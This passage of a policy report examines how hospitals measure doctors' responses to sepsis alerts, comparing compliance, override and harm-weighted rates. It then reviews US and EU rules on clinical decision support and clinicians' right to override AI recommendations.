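Five of the 135 justified overrides involved patients who had sepsis but refused treatment. Those overrides get full credit, although the alerts were relevant.

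After weighting, the hospital had an estimated 780 alerts that doctors should have followed, of which they followed 600 (77%). It had 1,920 that they should have overridden, of which they overrode 1,620 (84%). Without the weights, these rates would have been 87% and 73%, which would have made mistaken compliance look like a bigger problem than missed alerts.

The next year, managers urge doctors to respond to more alerts. The alert fires just as often for the same mix of patients, and reviewers again read 150 cases of each kind.

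| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated within 30 minutes | 90% | 96% |
| Compliance rate | 33% | 45% |
| Followed when they should have been | 77% | 85% |
| Overridden when they should have been | 84% | 71% |
| Appropriate response rate | 82% | 75% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Total harm, with F = 2 and O = 8 | 2,040 | 2,040 |

Compliance rose by 12 points, but the estimated harm did not change. Doctors missed 63 fewer alerts but wrongly followed 252 more, which is four unnecessary treatments for each missed alert avoided. The campaign helped patients on balance only if a missed case does more than four times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment. The small change in d′ suggests that doctors mainly lowered their threshold and did not become better at recognizing sepsis.

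The hospital can be fairly sure that unnecessary treatment increased, but not that missed alerts became rarer. The fall from 84% to 71% is too large to be chance, because both figures are accurate to within about four points. The rise from 77% to 85% could be chance, because the 77% has a confidence interval of roughly 68% to 86%. Reviewing more overrides would do the most to narrow that interval, since each override in the first year's sample represents 12 alerts.

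Some information has to come from outside the alert log. The hospital should measure the time from arrival to the first antibiotic for every patient who came in with sepsis, whether or not the alert fired, and count serious side effects among all treated patients. Reviewers also need a sample of patients without an alert to find cases of sepsis that the software missed. For a small random share of alerts, the software could prompt the doctor to record whether they already suspect sepsis before it shows its recommendation. The hospital could then calculate the two reliance rates.

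## What regulators, payers and accreditors require

As of late 2026, none of the American and European rules described below requires anyone to check whether an override was right, so a hospital that reviewed 300 responses a year to its sepsis alert would be doing so by choice. Several of the rules cover software design, and the one that deals most directly with clinicians' responses applies to the companies that sell record systems. Medicare planned to single out clinicians who seldom followed decision support, but it halted the program before doing so.

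### The feedback function in certified record systems

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification program for electronic record systems. Vendors have a strong reason to take part because hospitals and doctors need certified software for a Medicare program that affects their payments (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*). In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

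One ONC certification criterion covers CDS, which ONC calls "decision support interventions". The software must let users send feedback about an alert and let designated staff export that feedback in a computer-readable format (ONC, *Decision support interventions*, 2025). Each record must contain at least the alert, the action taken, any user feedback, the user's identity, the date and the location.

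A hospital could use these fields to calculate a compliance rate for each ward or doctor. The clause doesn't define "action taken", so a click on "accept" and a signed order could both qualify. The required fields also don't include the time of treatment or whether the alert was relevant. The comments could help analysts find broken alerts, but ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) notes that the program doesn't require anyone to give feedback. A vendor can therefore meet the requirement even if its customers never use the feedback function.

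The clause also leaves out the alerts that most need checking. ONC first proposed it for all decision support, but the final version covers only "evidence-based" tools, as Drummond Group's *Unveiling Progress* explains. Software that derives its rules from training data counts as "predictive" and is excluded. The clause therefore covers a reminder based on a kidney guideline but not a machine learning sepsis alert such as COMPOSER.

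In December 2025, ONC proposed to cut back the criterion (Federal Register, 2025). The proposal would keep the feedback clause and change only its numbering. It would remove the requirement for vendors to supply "source attributes", which describe how a tool was built and tested, and the requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC argued that it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at a source attribute since the first certified products with this function arrived in early 2025.

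That argument is fairly weak, because hospitals did not have to publish what their staff looked at, and a year is a short time to replace a bad model. Vendors told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. This is plausible for a doctor on a busy ward, but the people who choose a hospital's software have more use for it. ONC once estimated that its transparency rules could save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to better sepsis models, but it now thinks these benefits are not appearing. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the criterion as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

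ONC published the final rule on October 28, 2026, with most of the changes to decision support taking effect on December 28. The rule removed both requirements, but the Legal 500 and National Law Review do not list the feedback clause among the removals. A hospital can therefore still expect to export a log of responses to its simpler alerts, but it will have to negotiate for a vendor's test results or run its own tests.

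### The FDA and time-critical decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide which CDS products are medical devices. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

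In January 2026, the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* replaced the 2022 version. Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion for non-device software, so it counted as a device. National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of this language and now considers urgency and the level of automation under the fourth criterion. At least one passage in the new version still applies the old rule, possibly by oversight.

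Lawyers have interpreted the change in different ways. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* predicts that clinicians will be able to use software in more ways without it counting as a device. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* concludes that software for time-critical decisions is still a device, and cites the FDA's warning that automation bias is a particular danger when time is short. A sepsis alert vendor would be unwise to assume that its product is exempt.

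The 2026 guidance also allows for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. National Law Review points out that the FDA hasn't explained how it will decide when that is the case. Even the kidney specialists at Vanderbilt sometimes disagreed about whether an alert was relevant, so it will not always be obvious whether only one recommendation is appropriate.

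The fourth criterion usefully encourages vendors to show their reasoning, but it does not address what clinicians do with it. Clinicians could still dismiss or accept a sepsis alert in two seconds, even if it listed every measurement behind its score. The guidance sets no target for compliance or speed, and a vendor can meet the criterion without any data on overrides.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

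The European Union's AI Act places duties on hospitals as well as vendors. Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires an organization that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organization must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

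Neither article applies to hospital software yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the part of the Act that contains both articles will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. This group includes software for triaging emergency patients. Systems that are high-risk under product safety law, including many medical devices, have until August 2, 2028.

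The requirement for authority could matter most to nurses. The cancer nurse at UC Davis believed that she needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert. A European hospital with such a rule might struggle to show that its nurses were overseeing the software. The hospital could still make doctors responsible for oversight, in which case nurses would continue to need their approval.

The Act doesn't require a sepsis alert's log to show how the clinician responded. A hospital may still cite its override rate as proof that its oversight is real, since overrides show that staff can and do reject the software's advice. This would press clinicians to override alerts rather than comply with them, as they are usually pressed to do. But the override rate would be no better a measure than the compliance rate, because a department whose doctors dismissed every alert unread would appear to have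 the most active oversight.

### Joint Commission guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, explains that the guidance is voluntary. A hospital therefore does not lose accreditation for ignoring it.

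Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals set up processes for deploying, validating and testing AI tools. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that they also recommend more intensive monitoring where the risk is higher, and that each hospital name the people responsible for it. A hospital can do the work itself or contract it out, including to the company that supplies its record system. Using that company is convenient, but it would be checking its own product if it also built the alert.

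This approach encourages hospitals to measure how accurate an alert is on their own patients. Accuracy is a better starting point than the compliance rate, because measuring it can reveal a positive predictive value of 12% before anyone blames doctors for low compliance. But the approach doesn't cover what happens after the alert fires, and an accurate alert can still prompt the wrong treatment, as may have happened with the kidney alerts in ELAIA-1.

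The guidance also recommends confidential reporting of safety events to independent bodies. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an article in *JAMA*, adds that hospitals should include AI incidents in their existing reporting systems. Such reports can uncover dangerous faults, but they depend on someone connecting the harm to the software. If a patient without sepsis gets an antibiotic because of an alert and has kidney damage a week later, the staff may never make that connection. Reports also can't show how often alerts lead to harm, because nobody reports the alerts that clinicians handled well.

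Stronger incentives may follow. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that the two organizations planned a series of playbooks and then a voluntary certification for hospitals. If hospitals have to submit evidence of monitoring to be certified, they will probably choose the compliance rate because it is the easiest figure to submit, unless the playbooks call for a better measure.

### Medicare's imaging program

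Medicare ties hospital payments to sepsis treatment through SEP-1, but that measure does not track whether anyone followed an alert. Medicare's program for medical imaging would have gone further, under a 2014 law that required doctors to consult decision support software whenever they ordered an advanced scan, such as a CT or MRI, for a Medicare outpatient. The software compared the order with "appropriate use criteria", guidelines on which scan suits which patient.

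*Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, describes how software checked doctors' orders for scans against criteria. The software recorded whether the order met the criteria, or that no criteria applied. The doctor could order the scan either way. CMS was eventually to identify doctors with unusual ordering patterns and make them get approval before ordering scans, which would have created a national compliance target for individual clinicians.

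An invented example shows how such a target could pick out the wrong person.

| | Family doctor | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Scans ordered | 200 | 200 |
| Orders that went against the criteria | 20 | 50 |
| Adherence rate | 90% | 75% |
| Orders against the criteria that had a sound reason | 10 | 45 |
| Orders against the criteria without one | 10 | 5 |

The specialist has the lower adherence rate but placed half as many unsound orders. CMS had some protection against this problem because the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, allowed it to look for outliers within "priority clinical areas" and so compare orders for similar conditions. But two patients with back pain can still differ a great deal, and the software could not credit a doctor for a justified exception. It would also have counted an order that met the criteria as a success even if the patient didn't need the scan.

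CMS never published a method for finding outliers. In 2023 it proposed pausing the program, saying it had "exhausted all reasonable options" for making it work as the law required. The main obstacle was checking claims in real time, according to the American College of Radiology (2023), and CMS worried that it would wrongly refuse to pay for some scans. It rescinded the regulations from January 1, 2024, and has set no date for a restart, according to MEDENT's *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Updates*, though the 2014 law remains.

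Physicians also complained about the process, which the Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Sunsets Beleaguered Appropriate Use Criteria Program* calls burdensome, costly and duplicative. Radiologists were more favorable to the program, which was meant as an alternative to asking insurers for approval before every scan. The American College of Radiology (2024) reported that CMS still encouraged hospitals that had installed the software to keep using it.

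CMS stopped the program because it couldn't process the claims, before anyone could check whether the doctors it would have flagged were making poor ordering decisions. The program's failure is therefore poor evidence about whether adherence is a valid measure of good ordering.

### Bills on the right to override

U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* on October 9, 2025, to protect clinicians who disagree with software. PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee.

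The bill would require employers to let clinicians override AI recommendations promptly when their judgment calls for it. Employers would also have to train staff, review how well the AI performs, and set up a committee that includes workers who are not managers. The bill would also restrict sharing of override data that identifies a clinician. The aim is to bring b, the reward for compliance in the earlier formula, close to zero.

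Reviewers don't need names to calculate the share of relevant alerts that doctors followed, so a hospital can keep names out of shared data and still measure its alerts. However, Congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act* warns that override logs could still come out in malpractice cases. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may prefer to follow a doubtful alert, whatever the employer's policy. Congress.wiki also expects the bill's penalties to raise insurance costs and discourage hospitals from adopting AI.

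California's legislature passed such a bill, AB 2575, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Assemblymember Liz Ortega wrote the bill, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the California Nurses Association and the state's labor federation as its sponsors.

AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against health workers solely for overriding software within their scope of practice, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that it would also have stopped a company whose software harmed a patient from escaping liability by arguing that a nurse or doctor should have overridden it. Without such a rule, a vendor can benefit from clinicians' trust in its product and still blame them when following it harms a patient.

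National Nurses United, the union that surveyed nurses about AI, supported the bill as a protection for clinical judgment. A coalition that included hospitals and physicians opposed it, arguing in a letter published by the California Hospital Association that workers could override the software without review or supervision and that patients could be harmed. The objection has some merit, because reviewers have found many missed alerts and a legal right to override does not reduce them. But a hospital can review overrides to learn from them without punishing anyone.

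Lawmakers also sent the governor AB 1979, which would have taken effect in January 2027 if he signed it. The bill would have banned using AI for clinical work that the law reserves for licensed professionals, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*. Neither California bill would have required hospitals to measure whether clinicians' overrides were right.

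### The case for simple reporting

Regulators have good reasons to prefer simple counts. Hospitals already have the logs, counts are more consistent than expert judgments, and an unusual count can reveal a broken alert. The imaging program is also a reason to avoid more ambitious measures, because CMS couldn't run it even with software making the judgments.

Case review is feasible for a few alerts but not for all of them. The upper limit in Persell and colleagues' 2010 study of exceptions was five minutes a case. At that rate, two reviewers who each read 300 responses to one alert each year would need 50 hours between them. Sepsis cases probably take longer, and at 20 minutes each the reviewers would need 200 hours. The Mayo Clinic had about 1,500 interruptive alerts in 2023, and reviewing all of them at five minutes a case would take 75,000 hours a year.

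Simple counts are hardest to justify when a regulator publishes them or ties payment to them. A public ranking would partly compare hospitals' counting rules and the quality of their alerts, and tying payment to the rate could distort decisions, as the pneumonia deadline did.

A sensible rule could require simple logs for every alert and case review for a few high-risk ones. ONC could extend the feedback clause to predictive tools, define "action taken", and require the times of the alert and any resulting order to be recorded. Accreditors could ask each hospital to review a random sample of followed and overridden alerts for one or two conditions a year and show what it changed as a result. Neither requirement would need a public score or a target for individual clinicians.
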